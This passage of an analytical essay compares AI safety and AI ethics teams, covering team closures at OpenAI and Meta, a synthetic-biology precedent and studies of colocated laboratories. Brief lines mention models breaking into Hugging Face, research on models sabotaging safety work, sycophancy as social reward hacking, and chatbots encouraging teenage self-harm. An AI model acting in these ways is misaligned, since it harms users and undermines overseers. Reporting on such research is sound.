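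However, these studies mostly compare responsible-AI staff with product developers, not with safety researchers. Deng and colleagues treat responsible AI as a broad field, so their search terms included "safety" and "red teaming". A red-teamer with two days to test a model might make the same complaints as a fairness specialist. The evidence is also mainly self-reported. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

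### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI should be a good test of whether companies always favour safety researchers over ethicists. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) argues that its executives have presented safety mainly as preventing catastrophe, and have deflected attention from nearer concerns such as lost jobs. In 2023 the company also made an unusually precise promise to devote 20% of its computing power over four years to Superalignment, a team of safety researchers working on how to control AI systems more intelligent than people.

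Such a team needs chips because much of its research consists of experiments on models. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to people familiar with the team, it never received the promised share. Quartz, relaying the same report, adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. A later New Yorker investigation, as summarized in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, put the team's share at 1–2%, or between a twentieth and a tenth of what was promised.

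With so much of the allowance unused, the promise's four-year term is a weak reason for refusing the team's requests for computing power. OpenAI could still argue that most of the computing power was to come later, since the team lasted less than a year.

Superalignment's two leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI then dissolved the team and folded its work into broader research. The company later broke up its AGI Readiness team in the same way. In September 2024 it created a Mission Alignment team to promote its stated aim that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven members moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Achiam had left the company by August 2026.

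In the latest case, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams now share the work, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Ethics staff did no better that summer, when OpenAI's ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, left at around the same time as its previous head of safety.

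TNW also gives the case for spreading the work across product teams. Managers can ignore warnings from a central team, while specialists who sit with the engineers may find problems sooner. In early August OpenAI slowed development of its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached a critical threshold, so some check was still working. But the company has not said who made that decision, and a specialist inside a product team may find it harder to stop that team's launch.

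OpenAI's written rules give safety staff less power than they might appear to. According to Fortune (2026), its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy, commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, decides whether to release a model, and an internal safety group only makes recommendations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI at 75% for the clarity of this procedure, but at zero on whether it has a management committee that meets regularly to discuss risk.

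*Who Can Say No?* (2026) calls on every organisation that builds or uses frontier systems to state publicly who can stop one, rather than only recommend or request a delay. It compares this power to that of the stations in a rocket launch, any of which can stop the launch with a single "no-go". OpenAI's safety group does not have such a veto, and judging by the interviews, most responsible-AI staff elsewhere do not either. Neither field seems to have a clear advantage on this measure.

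### Meta's responsible-AI team

Meta treated its ethics staff much as OpenAI treated its safety researchers. In June 2022 it moved its Responsible AI organisation into its Social Impact team, as part of a plan to give product groups ownership of their AI systems. Meta (2022) explained that its central AI organisation had struggled to integrate its work deeply enough with the products. Three months later Meta closed Responsible Innovation, a separate team that considered the harm Meta's products might do. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, notes that a vice president had praised the team only a year before.

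In November 2023 Meta also broke up its Responsible AI team. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) reports that most members went to the generative AI product team and others to AI infrastructure. Meta spokesman Jon Carvill told reporters that the company would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would continue to support this work across the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*.

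At both companies, most of the people affected seem to have kept a job but lost their team. They could still do good work, but they no longer had a shared manager to defend their budget or choose projects that no product group wanted. Microsoft's closure of Ethics and Society in 2023 was harsher because it was part of layoffs.

These closures are evidence against the idea that companies always protect safety researchers and sacrifice ethicists. They do not show that the two groups are equally secure, because they happened at different companies and journalists are more likely to report a team's closure than its growth. Companies also close product teams. OpenAI, for example, dropped its video app, Sora, while telling staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. Some employers seem to favour safety, most clearly the British institute, which kept its research on loss of control when it dropped bias as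 a topic.

### A precedent in synthetic biology

Synthetic biologists had tried to share a workplace with their critics years earlier. Synthetic biology involves redesigning living cells for purposes such as making fuel or medicine, and an accident or deliberate misuse could be dangerous. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) granted about $23.3 million to the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), a group of laboratories led by the University of California, Berkeley, and required the centre to study the ethical, security and social aspects of its work. Paul Rabinow, a Berkeley anthropologist, led this research from 2006.

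On paper the social scientists had high status, since their programme, Human Practices, was one of the centre's four main lines of research. *Bio-fabrication* (Bennett 2011), a doctoral thesis by one of Rabinow's closest collaborators, explains that the social scientists hoped to help shape the research from the start, rather than wait for the biologists' results and then comment on the implications.

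The biologists and the NSF wanted something more practical. In March 2010 the NSF criticised parts of the centre's research on security and risk as mainly observational, and recommended a change of leadership. Six months later Drew Endy, a bioengineer and the centre's strategic director, replaced Rabinow. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011. Three of his doctoral students also left.

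*Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011), a New York Times report copied on the campaign site GMWatch, gives both sides' accounts. Rabinow said he had proposed practical ways to improve security and that the centre had largely ignored them. He thought the scientists were indifferent to their responsibility to society, and feared that someone could modify a virus and release it on a plane or subway. The centre's director, Jay Keasling, replied that Rabinow had failed to communicate what he wanted or to carry it out. Keasling considered it "kind of far-fetched" that a terrorist would order custom genetic sequences from a company.

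Kevin Costa, the centre's administrative director, said that Rabinow never produced a handbook that scientists or industry partners could understand. Companies had also asked for advice on speaking to the public after a disaster and had not received it. Rabinow answered that his work was not hard to understand and that a communication plan was not his responsibility. Costa's most plausible remark was that the biologists were waiting for Rabinow to lead while he was waiting for them to show more enthusiasm.

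Bennett attributes the failure partly to differences in authority and status, and partly to the habits that biologists and social scientists had each learned in training. He argues that scientists often expect ethicists to reassure the public. Bennett later ran the ethics work at a related laboratory, where one director said publicly that Bennett's job was to keep the bioengineers "from slipping into nerd rapture". The other director said privately that he wanted Bennett around only because "it was useful".

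Outside readers disagreed about who was at fault. Sharp (2012), in *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, writes that the biologists dismissed the social scientists' concerns, sometimes with hostility, and calls Rabinow's removal largely unexplained. But the NSF had given a reason, fair or not. Balmer and Bulpin, reviewing the book that Rabinow and Bennett wrote about the experience, report that some synthetic biologists thought it deliberately obscure and others thought it an undignified airing of private disputes. The failed collaboration also made others harder to start, and Balmer and Bulpin report that scientists elsewhere began to use Rabinow's name as shorthand for their worries about working with social scientists.

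Rabinow's rank and funding gave him little influence over the laboratories. He led a main research programme and received about $723,000 over five years, but he depended on the biologists to act on his advice. An AI company could likewise give an ethics team a senior title and a good budget without requiring anyone to follow its recommendations.

The comparison has limits. The dispute at SynBERC was between people who built things and people who studied the builders, and Rabinow's fear of an engineered virus would now count as a safety concern. So his position was more like that of a combined safety and ethics team facing product developers than that of ethicists facing safety researchers. Unlike Rabinow, many AI safety researchers are also engineers who share the developers' methods. SynBERC also had an outside funder that could insist on ethics research and then demand a new leader, whereas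 a company can close its ethics team without outside approval.

### Competing explanations

Companies may have made many of these decisions for commercial reasons, without preferring one field to the other. Deng and colleagues found that work on explaining models' decisions gained support when customers asked for it, and that the threat of regulation persuaded managers to spend more. OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, described its 2026 changes as streamlining. If companies support teams according to their commercial usefulness, fairness specialists who help a company sell to banks should be more secure than safety researchers who study machines that do not yet exist.

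Technical prestige would benefit people who build models, whatever risk they study. The shortage of designers and policy specialists in responsible-AI teams fits this explanation, as does Bennett's account of SynBERC. But prestige was not enough for Superalignment, which did not get its chips even though a company co-founder was one of its leaders. A good test would compare computer scientists who study fairness with policy specialists who study catastrophic risk. If the computer scientists had more resources, their technical skills would probably matter more than their subject.

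Outside funding has its clearest effects in universities. The NSF's grant created Rabinow's programme, and donors worried about human extinction have supported Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Outside funding doesn't explain well how OpenAI divided its own chips. Researchers could measure the influence of such funding by tracking a university centre's staff and its say in decisions before and after a large grant begins or ends.

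If political pressure is responsible, changes should follow elections and ministers' decisions, and should be larger in government bodies and companies with big government contracts than elsewhere. The American institute fits this well, because it dropped the vocabulary of both fields soon after a change of president. The British institute fits less well, because it had been moving towards security for a year before the minister changed its name.

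Demographic bias is harder to separate from the rest. Ali and colleagues found that raising ethical problems was riskier for people from marginalised backgrounds. If such people are more common in ethics teams than in safety teams, prejudice against them could look like a low opinion of their subject. The existing interviews are weak evidence on this, because only 43% of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed reported participants' gender and race, and many of those noted that white men were overrepresented. A better study would compare people of different backgrounds who do the same job in the same field, then check whether the gap between the fields shrinks after allowing for background.

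An employer's own records could help distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a company's safety and ethics teams each make 100 requests for computing power, and 80 of the safety requests and 20 of the ethics requests concern a model that is about to launch. Managers approve 75% of the launch requests and 25% of the others from both teams.

- Safety requests approved: (80 × 0.75) + (20 × 0.25) = 65
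- Ethics requests approved: (20 × 0.75) + (80 × 0.25) = 35

The gap of 30 requests comes entirely from what the teams asked to do, even though it looks like favouritism. If managers approved 75% of the safety team's launch requests and only 50% of the ethics team's, commercial usefulness would no longer be enough to explain the difference, and prestige or bias would become more likely.

Even this comparison could mislead. Managers may judge a test for discrimination irrelevant to a launch because they think little of the people proposing it, so someone outside the company would have to classify the requests without knowing which team made them.

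## Effects on hiring and on research topics

Money and status help decide whom a team can hire and which projects it can take on, but sharing a workplace might affect both more directly. A safety researcher who interviews job applicants alongside a sociologist may learn to value a different kind of candidate, or become interested in a colleague's problem after hearing about it every week. Evidence about hiring is scarce because employers seldom publish staff data by team. Research topics are easier to study because papers are public, and there is some causal evidence on what happens when scientists end up working near colleagues they did not choose.

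### Staff figures and what they leave out

Google's company-wide figures are typical of what employers have published. According to Fortune (2025), women held 32.8% of Google's leadership posts in 2024, up from 26.7% in 2020. The share of Black leaders rose from 2.6% to 5.1%, and that of Hispanic leaders from 3.7% to 4.3%. Black employees made up 5.7% of the workforce and Latino employees 7.5%. These figures don't separately cover the people who study AI's risks. The responsibility team that Google decided to move out of DeepMind in 2026 had about 90 members, too few to visibly change the percentages for a company of Google's size.

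British civil-service data have the same weakness. DSIT, the government department that runs the AI Security Institute, had 2,069 staff in March 2024, of whom 52.1% were women. By May the institute had just over 30 technical researchers. Replacing 30 men with 30 women would have raised the department's figure by only about 1.5 percentage points. A year later DSIT reported that 51.8% of its staff were women and that its average gender pay gap had widened from 0.5% to 2.3%, partly because more senior men held better-paid posts. Some of those men may work at the institute, but the departmental average does not show whether any do.

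An average can also hide opposite imbalances. Suppose a company has 20 safety researchers, four of them women, and 10 ethics researchers, eight of them women. The combined group looks fairly balanced at 40% women, but women make up 20% of the safety team and 80% of the ethics team.

Even company-wide diversity figures have become scarcer. Google, Meta and Microsoft all stopped publishing them in 2025, according to Allwork.Space's *Google, Meta, And Microsoft Quietly End Diversity Reporting As DEI Pullback Widens* (2025). SightsIn Plus reports that the last year covered was 2023 for Google and 2022 for Meta. Microsoft's final report, from October 2024, had 44 pages, including pay comparisons and data on who was leaving, according to Turner's *Microsoft Drops 2025 Diversity Report Amid Wider DEI Retreat*. Data on leavers would be especially useful for a mixed team, because an employer can recruit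 people from a new group and then lose them within a year.

Politics also makes recent changes in team diversity harder to interpret. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to act against what he called illegal preferences in diversity programmes, and the next month Google dropped its diversity hiring targets. If a team of safety and ethics researchers at Google became less diverse after that, the cause might be unrelated to the two groups working together.

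Published team lists are better evidence of researchers' disciplines than of their other characteristics. Microsoft and Cambridge name some of their researchers and describe their fields, but Anthropic's page for its Societal Impacts team does not list the members. None of the six employers appears to publish the gender, ethnicity or nationality of its safety and ethics staff, and guessing these from names and photographs would be unreliable. Nationality would be hard to interpret at the EU AI Office anyway, because its recruiters have been under pressure to represent all the member states.

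### New disciplines, new groups and new labels

When an employer says its AI research has become more diverse, it could mean that it hired from more disciplines or more demographic groups. It might also have renamed an existing team.

Hiring from more disciplines changes the methods a team can use. The British institute, for example, recruited psychologists and specialists in human–computer interaction to work alongside engineers. But a team with several disciplines can still come from one social class and a few universities, and a team of computer scientists from twenty countries may have nobody who knows how to run a long study of users. If women are more common in psychology than in computer science, hiring psychologists will also increase the number of women, but this increase can be misleading because managers may treat female engineers exactly as before.

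Transferring staff can look like new hiring. If a safety division of 60 people with four social scientists absorbs an ethics team of 20 with twelve, its share of social scientists rises from about 7% to 20% without any hiring. Google made this kind of change in 2024 when it moved its Responsible AI teams to DeepMind. To find out whether the merged division then hired differently, one would have to compare people who joined the company after the transfer with earlier recruits to similar jobs.

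Even a real change in recruits might be a selection effect that began before the teams mixed. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, studied the responsible-AI principles, job adverts, publications and patents of more than 8,700 companies. They argue that many AI scientists care about responsible practices, and that companies competing for these scientists adopt principles to attract them. A company might set up an ethics team for the same reason. It would then receive more applications from ethically minded engineers before any ethicist had sat on a hiring panel.

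### What company researchers publish

Two large studies have measured what companies publish about AI's risks. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, collected about 680,000 peer-reviewed papers by companies that held at least one AI patent, and more than five million from 100 leading universities, all published between 2010 and 2022. They trained software to recognise responsible-AI papers and checked the results with a keyword search and a language model, which gave similar patterns.

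Of the 519 companies that had published any AI research, 34.5% had published at least one paper on responsible AI. The 100 leading companies devoted a smaller share of their AI research to the subject than the 100 leading universities did, though IBM, Google and Microsoft were comparable to elite universities. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with at least one company author stayed between 20% and 23% at three leading responsible-AI conferences, but rose from 29% to 37% at ten general AI conferences.

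These figures understate companies' influence. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the responsible-AI conferences had at least one author from industry. Google contributed to ten and Microsoft to nine.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the abstracts of 391 responsible-AI papers written only by company researchers with those of 10,408 written only by academics. The company papers focused on technical matters such as explaining a model's decisions and making algorithms fair. Academics wrote more about moral questions, accountability, human rights and the environment. Both groups wrote about privacy. Company researchers also tended to take up some subjects after academics had introduced them.

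Ahmed and colleagues excluded papers that academics and company researchers wrote together. This kept the two groups separate for comparison but left out one of the main ways ideas pass between them. They also trained their software to identify responsible AI research using papers from FAccT, AIES and a third conference. The software may therefore have classified much alignment research as ordinary AI research, so the study is a better guide to companies' work on ethics than to their work on safety. The data end before chatbots became widespread.

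In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) covered the next few years and included safety. They began with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. In most of their analysis, they credited each institution for its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI researchers among its four authors counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

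Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly focused on alignment and testing, mostly before a model's release, while work on ethics and bias was much more prominent at universities. Their conclusion that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias goes too far, since Anthropic's studies of discrimination and of a publicly written constitution appeared in the period they covered.

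They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative-AI papers for words connected with high-risk uses. The table gives their counts and the corresponding rates, because the universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
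| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Advertising and recruitment | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, perhaps because customers complain when a chatbot invents facts. They wrote about medicine and misinformation at less than half the universities' rate. Both groups almost ignored persuasion and sycophancy. Strauss and colleagues add that none of these papers dealt with addiction or people forming relationships with AI. Their search terms included "addictive" but no word for companionship or attachment, so the search could easily have missed papers on relationships.

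Papers are also an imperfect guide to what company researchers work on. Strauss and colleagues note that Google DeepMind may be publishing less to keep ideas from competitors. If a company studies how its chatbot affects lonely users and keeps the results to itself, a count of papers will wrongly suggest that nobody there was interested in the question.

Neither study compares employers that have both safety and ethics researchers with employers that have only one kind. Both compare industry with universities, and a large university may also have both kinds. At most, they show that a mixed staff does not guarantee a broad published agenda. At least three of the five companies in the 2025 study had hired from both fields, yet company research still focused heavily on alignment and testing. Anthropic's website has a similar imbalance, with 51 posts from its alignment team and 25 from Societal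 Impacts, though posts range from short notes to a study of 81,000 people.

### Laboratories that had to move

Researchers who choose to work near one another may already have wanted to collaborate. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, avoided this problem by studying laboratories that had little choice about where they were located. After France banned asbestos from public buildings, the Jussieu university campus in Paris began clearing its buildings in 1997. A separate public body managed the work, and laboratories often had to move at short notice. The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and split up 248 pairs that had shared one.

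Catalini used a difference-in-differences design, comparing how often each pair published together before and after a move and using other pairs over the same years to account for general trends. Pairs did not start collaborating more before they became neighbours, which suggests that the laboratories had not arranged the moves to suit their research.

Sharing a building made two laboratories about 3.5 times more likely to publish together in a given year. Such collaboration was rare to begin with, at 0.4% of pairs a year, and the increase appeared only two or more years after the move. It was clearest among laboratories that had previously worked on different topics and cited different literature. Catalini's explanation is that these scientists had known little about one another's work, whereas scientists in neighbouring fields could already meet at conferences.

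Neighbouring laboratories' interests also moved closer together but remained largely separate. Catalini scored the overlap between two laboratories' reference lists from 0 to 1, excluding joint papers because their references would match automatically. The average score was about 0.17. After five or more years in the same building, a pair's lists were 20% more similar, which would raise that average to about 0.21.

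Laboratories that moved apart published together about as often as before, but gradually came to read different work. They also produced fewer highly cited joint papers, while laboratories that became neighbours produced more. Keeping a collaboration going at a distance seems easier than starting one, though distance may make the work harder to do well.

The moves did not make the campus more collaborative overall. Laboratories did more of their research internally while they were relocating. They gained some joint work with neighbours but lost more than twice as much with laboratories elsewhere on campus. An employer that merges its safety and ethics teams should therefore check both whether staff are writing more papers with each other and whether they are writing fewer with people outside.

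### Ninety minutes in the same room

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) used random assignment, whereas Catalini's laboratories did not move at random. The 402 participants were researchers at Harvard Medical School and its hospitals who were interested in grants for new uses of medical imaging, and they had to attend one of three evening events to apply. Each evening, the organisers randomly divided them among four rooms. For 90 minutes they took turns standing beside a poster of their own idea and walking around to discuss other people's.

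Applications were due four weeks later. Among pairs who had attended on the same evening but in different rooms, 0.16% (33 pairs) applied for a grant together. Among pairs who had shared a room, 0.28% (19 pairs) did, an increase of 75%. Boudreau and colleagues calculate that about eleven of the 19 would have applied together anyway, so sharing a room led to about eight extra partnerships. Because so few pairs applied, the confidence interval is wide, from 4% to 112%.

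Almost all the benefit went to pairs from the same clinical area, such as two cancer specialists. Sharing a room raised their rate of joint applications from 0.35% to 0.94% but had no clear effect on pairs from different areas. In Paris, the less similar laboratories benefited more. The time available may explain the difference, because strangers with little in common might find a joint project over several years but not in one evening and the month after it.

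In a related experiment, reported in *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) varied which scientists met at a medical research symposium, used electronic badges to record patterns in their conversations, and tracked what 15,817 pairs later published. According to a plain-language summary of the paper, scientists learned more from each other when they had some interests in common, but could see each other as competitors if they worked in the same field. Safety and ethics researchers who study the same language models with different methods seem to have about the right amount of overlap.

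### Why the results may not carry over

In both Paris and Boston, scientists mainly lacked information about one another, which a meeting or a shared corridor could easily supply. But safety and ethics researchers often know roughly what the other field does, and some of them think it is a mistake. An ethics researcher who accepts the distraction argument will not drop it after seeing an alignment poster, and a closer look at the work could even convince them further.

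The Harvard researchers also had an immediate reason to cooperate, because every application needed at least two people and up to $800,000 was available. Boudreau and colleagues point out that academics are freer to choose their partners than company staff, whose managers are central to forming teams. A manager at Google or Anthropic can assign people who have never met to a joint project, or block one that researchers are eager to start.

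Sharing an employer often matters much less than sharing a building. Google DeepMind has staff in London and California, and the British institute announced a San Francisco office in 2024. Researchers on different continents might benefit from a common manager or internal documents, but not from overhearing each other at lunch.

The effect is also small in absolute terms. A company with 20 safety researchers and 10 ethics researchers has 200 possible pairs with one person from each group. At the rates in the Harvard experiment, the expected number of joint applications would rise from about 0.3 to about 0.6. An employer that wants joint work would do better to assign it or pay for it than to rely on chance meetings.

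A measure of similarity between two groups does not show which one changed. Two laboratories of equal standing that grow more alike have probably both learned something, but a small ethics team that depends on a large safety team for computing power may do most of the adapting. Anyone who repeats Catalini's analysis on AI researchers should record which group's reading changed.

### Why both fields now study manipulation and dependence

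Researchers from both traditions now study how AI can manipulate or flatter people, and how people come to rely emotionally on chatbots. Shared workplaces might have caused this overlap. A specialist in reward hacking and a specialist in vulnerable users could together explain sycophancy, as in Google DeepMind's account of "social reward hacking".

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published its study of sycophancy one day after a test of whether models would sabotage safety research. The dates don't show whether a conversation between colleagues led to either study.

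New products could have led to the same convergence without any contact between the fields. Once millions of people were confiding in chatbots, anyone who studied AI's risks had a reason to look at the consequences. Strauss and colleagues describe lawsuits against Character.ai over bots that were allegedly addictive by design and encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher who had never met could both read about these lawsuits and start similar projects.

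The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to assess harmful manipulation, so they need people who can measure it. Funding can also draw researchers at separate universities to the same problems. The British institute's alignment fund supported 60 projects in its first round and had reached £27 million by February 2026, about three times the largest budget planned for the institute's systemic safety grants.

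Products seem to explain the timing better than workplaces do. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft had all hired from both fields well before 2025, but companies and universities were still writing about persuasion and sycophancy at almost the same low rate. If a mixed staff were enough to prompt this research, those companies should have been ahead. But six company papers are too few to rule out an effect, and companies may have kept other work private. The finding that company researchers often take up responsible-AI subjects after academics do also suggests that they get ideas from published research, not only from colleagues.

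Workplaces may have had more influence on how researchers approached these subjects. Close contact probably makes it easier to adapt the other field's terms, as Gabriel did, or to combine psychological experiments with technical changes inside a model, as the British institute did. Both pieces of work benefited from the right mix of skills, though neither required colleagues to discover that manipulation was a problem.

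Google's reorganisation in April 2024 offers a way to separate the explanations. A researcher could compare the references in papers by the responsible-AI staff who moved into DeepMind with those in papers by the safety researchers already there, excluding papers the two groups wrote together. The same comparison for pairs of safety and ethics researchers at different universities would show how much the two fields were converging anyway. Only a larger increase in similarity at DeepMind would be evidence that the shared workplace had an effect. The Paris results suggest that this effect would take at least two years to appear, and the 2026 transfer may have interrupted the experiment by then.

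### The case for separate agendas

If safety and ethics researchers all study flattery by chatbots, fewer of them are left for subjects that belong to only one field. Research on chatbot conversations will miss data labellers and rejected job applicants, who may never talk to a chatbot. On the safety side, somebody has to work out what is happening inside a model, even when the answer doesn't immediately help protect anyone's rights.

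A common agenda is also likely to suit the employer. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have begun to treat bias as a personality trait that they can adjust before a model's release, rather than as a pattern of unequal results that must be measured in use. Research on a model's personality fits easily beside alignment research, whereas finding out which hospital patients or job applicants receive worse treatment requires data from customers and may create legal trouble. The two fields could therefore seem to be reaching agreement when both are moving towards work that is convenient for the company.

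Catalini's findings on separated laboratories provide some indirect support for keeping research groups apart. The separated laboratories came to explore different literatures, which Catalini suggests might lead to more original combinations of ideas later, though the study did not follow them long enough to find out. Its other results partly support proximity, since laboratories that became neighbours produced more highly cited papers together than they had before.

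Separate agendas work badly if one side lacks the evidence it needs. Independent researchers can ask questions that a company would avoid, but AI companies own most of the records of how people use AI. Strauss and colleagues propose graded access, in which verified academics could study limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Ethics researchers could then learn what an AI company's products do without joining the company and adopting its priorities.

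Temporary contact might preserve some of the advantages of both shared and separate workplaces. In Paris, laboratories that had been neighbours kept collaborating after they separated, even as their interests diverged. An AI company and a university could bring safety and ethics researchers together for a year to work on manipulation, then let them return to their own teams. The safety researchers could go back to interpretability and the ethics researchers to discrimination in hiring, but they would know whom to call about the next shared problem.
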